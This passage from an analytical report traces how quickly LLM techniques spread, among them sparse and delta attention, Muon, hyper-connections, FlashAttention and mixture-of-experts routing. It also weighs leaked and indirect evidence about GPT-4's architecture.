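This technique spread fast. It appears in eight of the 31 sheets, including those for models from Tencent, Z.ai, Baidu, Moonshot and Mistral, and four more sheets are for models with their own form of sparse attention. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. According to Raschka's notes on the two models, K3.1 Pro keeps 69 of K3's 93 layers unchanged and converts the other 24 to sparse attention. Architectural changes usually have to wait for a new pre-training run, but this one didn't because Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro further from K3.

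The 69 unchanged layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot published in October 2025 in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model. Each layer keeps a fixed-size memory instead of storing keys and values for individual tokens. For each new token, the layer looks up what the memory holds for that token's key and writes in only the difference from the new value, while older contents gradually fade. K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, used the method nine months later, and Z.ai used it in GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026.

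*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) justifies adopting it with tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Switching from the rival Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in some Qwen models, lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. The developer ran these tests itself on small models, but adoption decisions usually rest on this kind of evidence.

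Muon replaces the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. AdamW, the earlier standard, scales each parameter's update separately. Muon treats the whole matrix of updates as one object, which stretches some directions strongly and others hardly at all. It sets all these stretch factors (the singular values) close to 1, so that weak directions also get trained. Computing them exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a formula that uses only matrix multiplication. In the last two of its ten rounds, DeepSeek-V4's version changes each stretch factor s to

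2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 0.999 after two. The first eight rounds use other coefficients, which multiply very small factors by about 3.4 per round.

Keller Jordan and colleagues published the Muon optimizer in late 2024. Moonshot showed in February 2025 that it worked at larger scale and used it for Kimi K2 that July, about seven months after Jordan's write-up. DeepSeek had used it for V4 by June 2026, though it kept AdamW for a few parts, such as the token embeddings. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Muon also treats each attention head's query matrix separately, a refinement that the model's report says had also been validated in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. It is hard to tell whether Muon is now the default, because Raschka's fact sheets rarely mention optimizers.

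The newest changes are to the residual connection. Hyper-connections, from a September 2024 preprint, carry several parallel copies of each token's vector through the model and mix them at every block. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable in models with many such layers. If mixing enlarged the vectors by 10% per layer, they would be about 300 times their original size after 60 layers. DeepSeek's fix, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1, so mixing cannot enlarge the vectors.

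DeepSeek published mHC, a form of hyper-connections, around the start of 2026 and used it in V4 by June. The V4 report lists mHC as an upgrade over DeepSeek-V3's conventional residual connections, which confirms that V3 did not have hyper-connections. Z.ai used mHC in GLM-5.3-Flash, and recent Tencent and Baidu models also use hyper-connections. Moonshot instead used attention residuals in K3, which let a layer weigh the outputs of earlier layers. Raschka puts their overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use.

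### The dates compared

The recent lags are shorter than the old ones, but they exclude techniques that have yet to be adopted, and several measure the time from a developer's paper to its own next model. It is fairer to compare how many techniques reached a leading model within two years of publication. Of the six techniques below from 2018 to 2021, only pre-normalization and RoPE did. Grouped-query and latent attention both reached one in that time, but they are the only later techniques old enough to have had the full two years, and two cases are too few to prove that adoption has sped up.

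Each default date in the table is the earliest at which the evidence above supports calling the technique standard, so the true date may be earlier.

| Technique | Published | First use by a leading developer | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalization | Sep 2018 | GPT-2, Feb 2019 | by 2025 |
| RMSNorm | Oct 2019 | Gopher, Dec 2021 | by 2025 |
| Multi-query attention | Nov 2019 | PaLM, by Apr 2022 | never |
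| SwiGLU | Feb 2020 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | by 2025 |
| Query-key normalization | Oct 2020 | Qwen3, by spring 2025 | common, not default |
| RoPE | Apr 2021 | PaLM, Apr 2022 | by 2025, now receding |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, Jul 2023 | by early 2026 |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024; Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | not reached |
| Muon | late 2024 | Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | unclear |
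| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Sep 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Sep 2025; Tencent and Z.ai, by Aug 2026 | not reached |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Oct 2025 | Kimi K3, Jul 2026; GLM-5.3-Flash, Aug 2026 | not reached |
| mHC | around Jan 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, by Jun 2026; GLM-5.3-Flash, Aug 2026 | not reached |

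## FlashAttention: dating a faster way to compute the same result

FlashAttention is a faster way of running ordinary attention on a graphics processor (GPU). It doesn't change the model's design or, apart from rounding, its output, so its use in training, unlike the number of key-value heads, can't be determined from an open-weight model's files. The evidence for when developers adopted it is what they and the maintainers of software libraries have written.

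### Why ordinary attention is slow

Attention spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on Nvidia's A100, a chip with 40 to 80 GB of main memory that delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The chip's 108 processing units also have 192 KB of on-chip memory each. This memory is about ten times faster but totals only about 20 MB.

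A standard implementation of attention writes each intermediate result to main memory and reads it back for the next step. For a text of N tokens, the scores (the products of queries and keys) and the weights softmax computes from them are each an N by N matrix.

At 32,768 tokens, such a matrix has about 1.07 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, it takes 2.1 GB for one head, while that head's queries take only 8.4 MB (at 128 numbers per token). Training takes even more memory because the backward pass, which computes the gradients, uses the weights again, so standard software keeps them for every head in every block. The model from the KV cache example, with 80 blocks and 64 heads per block, would need 11 TB to store them for one text of this length.

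### Tiles, running totals and recomputation

FlashAttention computes these matrices in tiles of, say, 128 by 128 entries (32 KB each) and never writes them to main memory. For each tile, it loads the matching slices of the queries, keys and values into on-chip memory, computes the scores and weights there, adds the tile's contribution to the output, and discards the tile.

Softmax makes this difficult because each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of the exponentials in its row, and that sum isn't known until the last tile. FlashAttention therefore keeps running totals for each row and divides at the end.

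Suppose the exponentials of a row's four scores are 1, 3, 4 and 2, the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each tile covers two of them. After the first tile, the sum of the exponentials is 4 and the weighted sum of the values is 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70. After the second tile, the sums are 10 and 270. The output is 270 / 10 = 27, exactly what softmax gives when applied to the whole row at once.

Real scores can be so large that their exponentials overflow, so the software first subtracts the largest score it has seen in the row, *m*. If a later tile contains a larger score, the old totals have to shrink to match. With ℓ as the running sum, *o* as the running weighted total, *s* as the scores in the new tile and *v* as the values, the update is:

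m′ = max(m, largest s)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(s − m′) v

The final output is o / ℓ, and the scaling cancels out in the division.

For the backward pass, FlashAttention stores only the output and the row totals, and recomputes each tile's weights when it needs them, so it does some of the arithmetic twice. In Dao and colleagues' test on GPT-2 medium, the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion FLOP, but traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

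FlashAttention's arithmetic and memory traffic still grow with the square of the text length, N, but the traffic is much lower than in standard attention. Standard attention needs on the order of Nd + N² accesses to main memory, where d is the length of a key. FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory, and d² is usually many times smaller than M. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

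Most of the techniques in the FlashAttention paper were older. Tiling is a classical technique, and the running softmax was published in 2018. In December 2021 Markus Rabe and Charles Staats showed that attention does not need memory proportional to N². But according to Dao and colleagues, all earlier implementations that recomputed values to save memory ran slower as a result. May 2022 is therefore a fair starting date for the version that both used less memory and ran faster, though an analyst who cared only about memory would start in December 2021.

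### The gains depend on the baseline

Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with three existing programs in whole training runs on eight A100s. One of the programs was the code Nvidia had used to set the record on MLPerf 1.1, an industry benchmark of training speed.

| Model | Baseline | Baseline time | With FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Nvidia's MLPerf record code | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes |
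| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 small | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days |
| GPT-2 medium | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |

FlashAttention was 3.5 times as fast as one common implementation, 1.7 times as fast as a better one, and 15% faster than the most carefully tuned one. The BERT runs also used shorter texts (512 tokens, against 1,024 for GPT-2), which leaves less room for a speedup. The GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention predicted text as well as the baseline models, as expected if the method computes the same result.

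The larger benefit may be training models on longer texts. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small took 3.6 days to train with a context of 4,096 tokens. That was less time than training took in Megatron-LM with a context of 1,024 tokens, and the model with the longer context predicted text better.

Researchers had already proposed many approximate forms of attention that do less arithmetic. Dao and colleagues say that these methods had not been widely adopted and that many of them saved no actual time. A developer who uses an approximation also has to check whether it makes the model worse.

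### Three more versions

FlashAttention relies on code written for a particular kind of chip, so Tri Dao and his collaborators have had to rewrite it as chips changed.

| Version | Published | Chip | Top speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Share of chip's maximum | Reported speed-up of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2022 | A100 | not given | 25–40% | up to 7.6× over PyTorch's attention |
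| 2 | July 2023 | A100 | 230 | 73% | 1.7–3.0× over version 1 |
| 3 | July 2024 | H100 | 740 | 75% | 1.5–2.0× over version 2 |
| 4 | March 2026 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% | up to 1.3× over cuDNN, 2.7× over Triton |

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reduced the arithmetic that the A100 does slowly, which is everything except matrix multiplication, and spread the work on long texts over more processing units. Dao credits part of this design to Phil Tillet, who had already used it in Triton, OpenAI's language for writing GPU programs. Version 2 computed attention about twice as fast as version 1, but training sped up less because attention is only part of it. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained 4% faster than with version 1 at 2,000 tokens of context and 29% faster at 8,000. Compared with training without FlashAttention, it was 38% faster at 2,000 tokens and about three times as fast at 8,000.

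Version 2 used only 35% of the capacity of Nvidia's next chip, the H100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75%, mainly by having the chip compute one tile's exponentials while it multiplies another tile's matrices, instead of doing these steps one after the other.

The next generation, Blackwell, doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but its B200 chip computed exponentials no faster. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated in *FlashAttention-4* that multiplying a typical tile's matrices now took as long as computing its exponentials. Their version computes 10–25% of the exponentials with an approximate formula on other parts of the chip. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's own library.

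FlashAttention's top speed rose sevenfold from version 2 on the A100 to version 4 on the B200. The chips' maximum speed rose about as much, so the new versions mostly kept up with the hardware, staying at a little over 70% of the maximum. This fits the argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such optimizations have a ceiling, because software can't exceed a chip's maximum speed.

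### Who used it, and when

The earliest dated training runs with FlashAttention are the BERT and GPT-2 runs in the original paper, but they don't count as first use by a leading developer because Dao and his colleagues were university researchers reproducing old models.

Meta's paper on the first LLaMA models, from February 2023, is better evidence. Meta's developers say they used an attention implementation from xformers, the company's open-source library, that was inspired by the work of Dao's team and of Rabe and Staats. This puts first use nine months after publication, or a little less, since training began before the release. It does not show that Meta ran the FlashAttention code itself. Barnett also lists FlashAttention among the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but his list includes techniques that were only inspirations, so it doesn't prove that either model used FlashAttention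 itself.

Dao wrote in July 2023 that FlashAttention had "seen wide adoption in large-scale training and inference of Transformers". He was in a good position to know, but he named no model and cited no source, so we have only the inventor's word for it. He also thanked Tillet for writing a version in Triton and Daniel Haziza for one in xformers. Tillet's version is a tutorial in a public repository, so we can't infer from it that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with FlashAttention.

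PyTorch, the open-source library in which many developers write their models, included FlashAttention in version 2.0, released on 15 March 2023, a little under ten months after the paper. Until then, users had to install a separate package. PyTorch (2023) announced a single attention function, still labelled beta, that chose the best of three implementations for the user's chip and inputs.

The function often could not pick FlashAttention, however. PyTorch lists the conditions in version 2.0:

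- The numbers had to be in a 16-bit format.
- The GPU had to be an Nvidia chip of the A100's generation or newer.
- Each head could have at most 128 numbers per token.
- The only mask allowed was the causal one, which stops a token from attending to later tokens.

If a model did not qualify, PyTorch used another method without stopping the program. PyTorch's older ready-made attention layer returned the attention weights by default. FlashAttention never stores those weights, so users of that layer also had to turn that option off to get the faster code.

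Developers who had written their own attention code also had to change it to call the new function, and some of the most widely used code changed late. Clay-Atlas (2024), a personal blog, reports that Hugging Face's Mistral code did not yet call PyTorch's function in October 2023, but that its Llama, Mistral and Gemma code did by August 2024. This is weak evidence for an exact date, but it suggests that use through the standard libraries trailed PyTorch's support by at least seven months.

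The gain from switching was smaller than the headline figures. Pasqualin, Guessous and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Models with Accelerated Transformers*, trained nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of GPT, on an A100. PyTorch's FlashAttention code cut the time per batch from about 143 to 113 milliseconds, or 21%. The PyTorch team ran the test, not FlashAttention's inventors, though Dao credits Guessous with bringing FlashAttention into PyTorch.

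### What a library release can date

A developer can switch to FlashAttention halfway through a training run, whereas a new activation function has to wait for the next pre-training run. Barnett points out that validating a technique that computes the same result takes a few passes on enough hardware rather than a large training run. A library release is therefore a reasonable date for when FlashAttention came into default use.

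A library's release date is a better guide to adoption when programs already call the function it improves. PyTorch 2.2 added version 2 of FlashAttention on 30 January 2024, 196 days after Dao's paper, and PyTorch (2024) reported that its attention function became about twice as fast. Programs that already used the function and met its conditions got the gain by updating PyTorch. But in March 2023 the function was new and hardly any program called it, so the release of PyTorch 2.0 only marks when FlashAttention became easy to use.

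Version 4 shows the difference between support and default use even more clearly. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* describes adding it to FlexAttention, a tool for writing custom forms of attention, but users have to install a development build of PyTorch and select the new code by name. PyTorch's maintainers also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 1,000 steps on 64 H100s, and the loss ended at about 3.7 with either the old or the new code. They evidently ran this test because code this complex can contain mistakes even when the method is equivalent on paper, but the run was tiny compared with pre-training such a model.

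FlashAttention and standard attention can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and adding the same numbers in a different way can change the last digits. Shah and colleagues found that version 3 in 16-bit numbers was more accurate than standard attention, because it keeps intermediate results in 32 bits. Version 4 approximates exponentials with errors about 600 times larger than those of the chip's built-in exponential function, but Zadouri and colleagues show that rounding either result to 16 bits adds a far larger error.

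The 8-bit mode of FlashAttention version 3 nearly doubles the speed of the matrix multiplication but loses accuracy, and Shah and colleagues needed two extra techniques to limit the damage. *FLAMIA* (November 2026) goes down to 4 bits, building on a 4-bit variant of version 4. Developers have to test whether a model still trains well with such low-precision numbers, so a library's release date doesn't show when they adopted these modes.

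| Technique | Published | First use by a leading developer | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 (an implementation it inspired) | available in PyTorch 2.0, Mar 2023; in Hugging Face's code for leading open models by Aug 2024 |

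## Dating techniques inside closed models

The dates so far come mostly from published reports, open-weight files and library releases. Many closed models have none of these, so Cottier and colleagues had to leave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 out of their count. They cited estimates of training compute for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but those estimates don't show which activation function either model uses.

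The missing models also differ from the documented ones. GPT-4 was the largest training run that Cottier's team knew of, but OpenAI declined to describe its architecture, size, hardware or training method in the March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. If leading developers adopt techniques before others do but take longer to describe them, dates taken from documented models are too late and the calculated lags are too long.

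### What each kind of evidence can prove

The best evidence that a closed model uses a technique is a technical statement from its developer. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes that family's models as sparse mixture-of-experts Transformers, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Google had described Gemini 1.5 the same way in February 2024, which proves that it was using the technique by then, though not when it began. Google also chooses what to disclose. It attributes part of Gemini 2.5's improvement to architectural changes made since Gemini 1.5 Pro, but does not name them.

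Court records are nearly as reliable, because lying in them carries penalties and they can include internal messages. But lawyers ask about whatever the dispute concerns, so copyright suits have revealed more about training data than about architecture. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, for instance, filings that became public in early 2025 quoted Meta employees discussing LibGen, a library of pirated books.

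When a mostly closed developer releases an open-weight model, the files are conclusive evidence of that model's design but much weaker evidence about the developer's other models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, which Nvidia lists among the leading open mixture-of-experts models, in August 2025. OpenAI was therefore using the technique by then, but the files can't show when it first did so. Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, the month it announced Gemini 1.5, and said it had built them from the same research and technology as Gemini. Gemini 1.5 used mixture of experts but those Gemma models did not, so their files would have been a misleading guide to its design.

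Talks by staff and slides by business partners rank lower. These people may well know the answer, but they speak loosely and rarely explain how they know. A supplier can take a figure from the press to illustrate a product. Leaks from unnamed sources are weaker still. They can be right in every detail, but nobody can check them, and several leaks may come from one person.

Inference from outside ranges from exact measurement to guesswork, so it is hard to place in this order. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the scores that services returned with their answers to recover the hidden dimension (the length of each token's vector) of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 for one and 2,048 for the other. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.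 These results are reliable but narrow. The hidden dimension doesn't determine the number of parameters, for example, because a mixture of experts can have many times more of them than a dense model of the same width.

Response times reveal some of the methods that make a service cheaper to run. Gu, Li and colleagues found in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) that seven providers, including OpenAI, reused stored work from one customer's prompts to process another's. Carlini and Nasr showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) that techniques that draft several tokens ahead can also be detected from response times. Studies like these show that a technique was in use by the date of the test, but a provider could have cached prompts for a year before anyone measured it.

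### Was GPT-4 a mixture of experts?

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so this question needs almost every kind of evidence above. The first public claims came in January 2023, seven weeks before GPT-4's release. Patel (2023), who runs the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, argued in *The AI Brick Wall* that dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were about to become too expensive. He estimated that a dense model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train, while one with 10 trillion would cost about $30 billion and take a million A100 chips more than two years. He wrote that OpenAI would use specific techniques in GPT-4 to get past this limit.

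In March 2023 the news site Semafor, which had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, reported that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters (Thompson, *GPT-4*, 2023). In June George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that the model consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a founder of PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people were passing such information around, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

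On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which they attributed to many sources. According to The Decoder, the leaked details gave GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of them active at a time. The Decoder considered that this confirmed most of what Hotz had said. The totals roughly agree, since 8 × 220 billion is 1.76 trillion and 16 × 111 billion is 1.78 trillion, but the number of experts differs by a factor of two. One explanation is that both accounts come from the same information and that somebody merged each active pair into a single expert of 220 billion. If so, they count as one report. Chintala's remark about information being passed around also suggests a shared source.

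Patel and Wong also made an argument from speed that anyone can check. A dense model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each token. People read about 250 words a minute, and fast readers up to 1,000, so Patel and Wong estimated that a chat service must generate 8 to 33 tokens per second for each user.

The leaked details include the layout OpenAI supposedly used to run the model, 128 A100 chips in 16 consecutive stages of eight. A token passes through the stages one after the other, so for a single user only eight chips are reading at any moment. At 2 terabytes per second each, they read 16 terabytes per second. With two bytes per parameter, the most that each design could deliver is:

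- Dense, 1.8 trillion parameters: 3.6 terabytes per token, or 4.4 tokens per second.
- Two active experts, 222 billion parameters: 0.44 terabytes per token, or 36 tokens per second.

Patel and Wong observed that OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on A100s for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. A dense model of GPT-4's reported size could not have run that fast at that price unless OpenAI had stored the parameters in fewer bits or used a different layout. Without those changes, the speed and price imply that GPT-4 was either sparse or much smaller than reported. Patel and Wong put the practical limit for a dense model on eight of the newer H100 chips at around 300 billion parameters, so a model somewhat smaller than that could have been dense and still fast enough.

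The leaked training figures also fit a sparse model. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training 222 billion active parameters on the reported 13 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At Patel's price of $1.50 per A100-hour, with the chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, that costs about $58 million, close to the leaked $63 million. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have cost about $470 million. This match rules out a careless invention, but a knowledgeable forger would also have made the figures consistent.

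At Nvidia's annual conference in March 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a model with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example in his keynote, and AIwire (2024) reported the figure as GPT-4's. The slide called the model "GPT-MoE", which many viewers took to mean GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). Nvidia still uses "GPT-MoE-1.8T" as a test case on its product page for the GB200 system, without saying whose model it is. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and probably knows GPT-4's size. But the figure had been public for eight months when Huang spoke, and Nvidia could have copied it because it needed a realistic large model to test.

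### The argument from answers that varied

In August 2023 the programmer Sherman Chann argued on his blog that GPT-4's varying answers to the same prompt at temperature zero were a sign that it used a mixture of experts. At that setting, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. In some mixture-of-experts designs, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens at once. Because a service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, one customer's tokens could crowd another's out of an expert and change the answer.

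The usual explanation at the time for why outputs varied between runs was rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. In *A question on determinism*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user blamed such differences in GPU arithmetic, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Rounding can have this effect, but it doesn't explain why the order of the additions would change from one run to the next.

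Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced differences in a model's output for the same input to changes in batch size. The software splits up its additions differently for large and small batches, and the batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Many people had assumed that a GPU's parallel units finish in a random order and that this changes the sums. Horace He and his colleagues at the company pointed out that running a language model involves no operation whose result depends on that order, and they showed that the same matrix multiplication gives identical results 1,000 times in a row.

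Horace He's team asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The team then rewrote the software so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, and all 1,000 answers were the same. The first version of the fix increased the time needed to serve a batch of requests to a smaller model from 26 to 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. This slowdown may be one reason why commercial services tolerate the variation.

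Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts, and He's team removed all the variation from its answers without changing how it assigns tokens to experts. A mixture of experts therefore doesn't have to behave as Chann supposed. Dense models' answers can vary too, because dense models also use normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the operations that He's team had to rewrite. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies batch size as the largest source of variation and reports reproducible runs on Qwen3-8B, a dense model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) adds that the number and generation of GPUs can change a model's answers.

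Nobody ran these tests on GPT-4, so crowding among its experts may have contributed to the variation in its answers. But if dense models and mixtures of experts both give varying answers, the variation is not evidence for either design.

The remaining evidence that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts is still strong. The reports came from several people with good contacts in the industry, and GPT-4's size and speed are hard to reconcile with a dense model. Google had also already published work on expert models with more than a trillion parameters, so the design was available. A fair estimate is a 95% chance that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts when it came out. The claim that it had sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each is perhaps 60% likely to be true, because it rests on a single account and Hotz's numbers contradict it.

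Thompson dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, and OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023. OpenAI therefore first used experts in a leading model in August 2022 if a finished model counts, or by March 2023 if the model must be publicly available. Shazeer and colleagues published the sparse expert layer in January 2017, so the lag for OpenAI alone was from five years and seven months to six years and two months.

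### Negative lags and withheld papers

OpenAI's first InstructGPT models are a documented case of a negative lag, because customers had them at least a year before they were publicly described in January 2022. The example is modest, since those early versions did not use reinforcement learning and further training on written examples was already a familiar idea. It is known only because OpenAI chose to mention it. If a developer never publishes a technique and nobody else finds it, there is no lag to measure.

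Deliberate publication delays make the problem worse. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed current and former Google DeepMind researchers, reported that the company had tightened its review of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI.

Publication counts are a poor way to detect whether a laboratory is withholding research, because a low count can also mean that the laboratory is small. Cottier and colleagues found only 163 works from OpenAI between 2010 and mid-2023, against 755 from DeepMind and about 10,000 from the rest of Google. But OpenAI was founded in 2015 and averaged only about 31 publishing authors a year. Its papers also received more citations on average than DeepMind's or Google's.

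An embargo on publishing a technique makes the inventor's lag look longer than it was and a rival's look shorter. Suppose a developer puts a technique into a model in January and publishes it in October, and a rival uses it that December. Measured from publication, the inventor's lag is minus nine months. A catalogue compiled from papers and public models would miss that and record a lag of two months for the rival, which was actually 11 months behind the inventor. A short lag between a paper and a competitor's model is therefore compatible with a long head start for the inventor.

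For closed models, an interval reflects the evidence better than a single date. It runs from the first date the developer could have been using the technique, given the evidence, to the first date it certainly was. Subtracting the publication date from both ends gives the range of possible lags. If no evidence fixes the early end, only an upper limit on the lag can be given. That limit can depend heavily on which evidence is accepted. If the leaks about GPT-4 are set aside, the first proof that OpenAI used mixture of experts is gpt-oss, and the upper limit rises by almost two and a half years.

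| Technique and model | Published | First use | Adoption lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert layers in GPT-4 | Jan 2017 | Aug 2022 to Mar 2023 | 67 to 74 months | leaks, speed and price (95% confidence) |
| Expert layers in any OpenAI model | Jan 2017 | by Aug 2025 | at most 103 months | released files of gpt-oss |
| Expert layers in Gemini | Jan 2017 | by Feb 2024 | at most 85 months | Google's statement on Gemini 1.5 |
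| First InstructGPT recipe | Jan 2022 | by Jan 2021 | −12 months or lower | OpenAI's own account |

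## Mixture-of-experts routing: an idea that waited for scale

If the leaks about GPT-4 are right, mixture of experts took more than five years to go from a Google paper to an OpenAI product. Google's researchers worked on the design for most of that time and described the problems they ran into, so the usual explanations for the delay can be checked against their reports.

### How a token reaches its experts

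A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layer in some or all of its blocks with many separate feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router that chooses among them. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, but Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced the version from which today's language models descend. A token with vector x goes through three steps:

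1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix, which gives one score sᵢ for each expert.
2. Softmax turns the scores into weights: pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)
3. The k experts with the highest weights process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs: y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), where the sum covers only those k experts.

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for four experts into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, only the first two experts run. Some models drop the other two scores before applying softmax, which raises the remaining weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

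Without a correction, the router comes to favor a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve, and attract even more tokens. When Shazeer's team left out the correction, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) was 39.8, against about 35.6 with a balancing term. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simpler balancing term, which training minimizes together with the ordinary loss:

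balancing loss = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it, and α is a small constant (0.01). With four experts and an even split, N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1. If every token goes to one expert with full weight, it is 4. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on another method. Its training procedure adds a small number to each expert's score before the router chooses, and adjusts that number down for overloaded experts and up for idle ones.

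A model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. In 58 of its 61 blocks, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so the experts hold 58 × 257 × 44 million, or about 656 billion, in total, but only 58 × 9 × 44 million, or about 23 billion, are active. The other 14 to 15 billion parameters, mostly for attention, are always active. The amount of arithmetic in training depends on the active parameters, so DeepSeek-V3 needed about one eighteenth as many FLOP per token as a dense model of the same size would.

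A model's active parameter count can depend on the counting rule. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion active parameters for a model with 31.7 billion in total, using Nvidia's convention of leaving out the table of input token vectors. Including the table raises the active count to 3.75 billion.

### From a recurrent network to the leading open models

Shazeer's team published five months before the Transformer paper, and put its experts between the layers of an LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time. In a test on a billion words of text, the team compared models that did the same amount of arithmetic. The largest, with 4,096 experts, had 24% lower perplexity than the baseline, but the gains shrank once the experts held more than a billion parameters. With 100 billion words, perplexity kept falling up to 68 billion parameters, where it was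 39% below the baseline, and rose at 137 billion.

Google's Mesh TensorFlow library brought expert layers to the Transformer in 2018, but according to Fedus and colleagues it came with no language results. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues reported results at scale in *GShard* (2020). They replaced every other feed-forward layer with an expert layer, sent each token to at most two experts and capped the number of tokens per expert. Their translation model had 600 billion parameters and trained in four days on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips. Google's best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, had taken six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well.

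Fedus and colleagues sent each token to one expert, although Shazeer's team had conjectured that a router needed at least two to learn anything. A model with 64 experts reached the dense baseline's quality in one seventh of the time on the same chips. Their largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters but scored 87.7 on a reading-comprehension test (SQuAD), below the 89.6 of their 395-billion-parameter model, which did about ten times as much arithmetic per token.

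Extra parameters seem unable to make up for very little computation per token. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used much larger experts, which raised the active parameters to 96.6 billion, compared with about 1.5 billion in the two earlier Google models.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | Jun 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.25% |
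| Switch Transformer (largest) | Jan 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |
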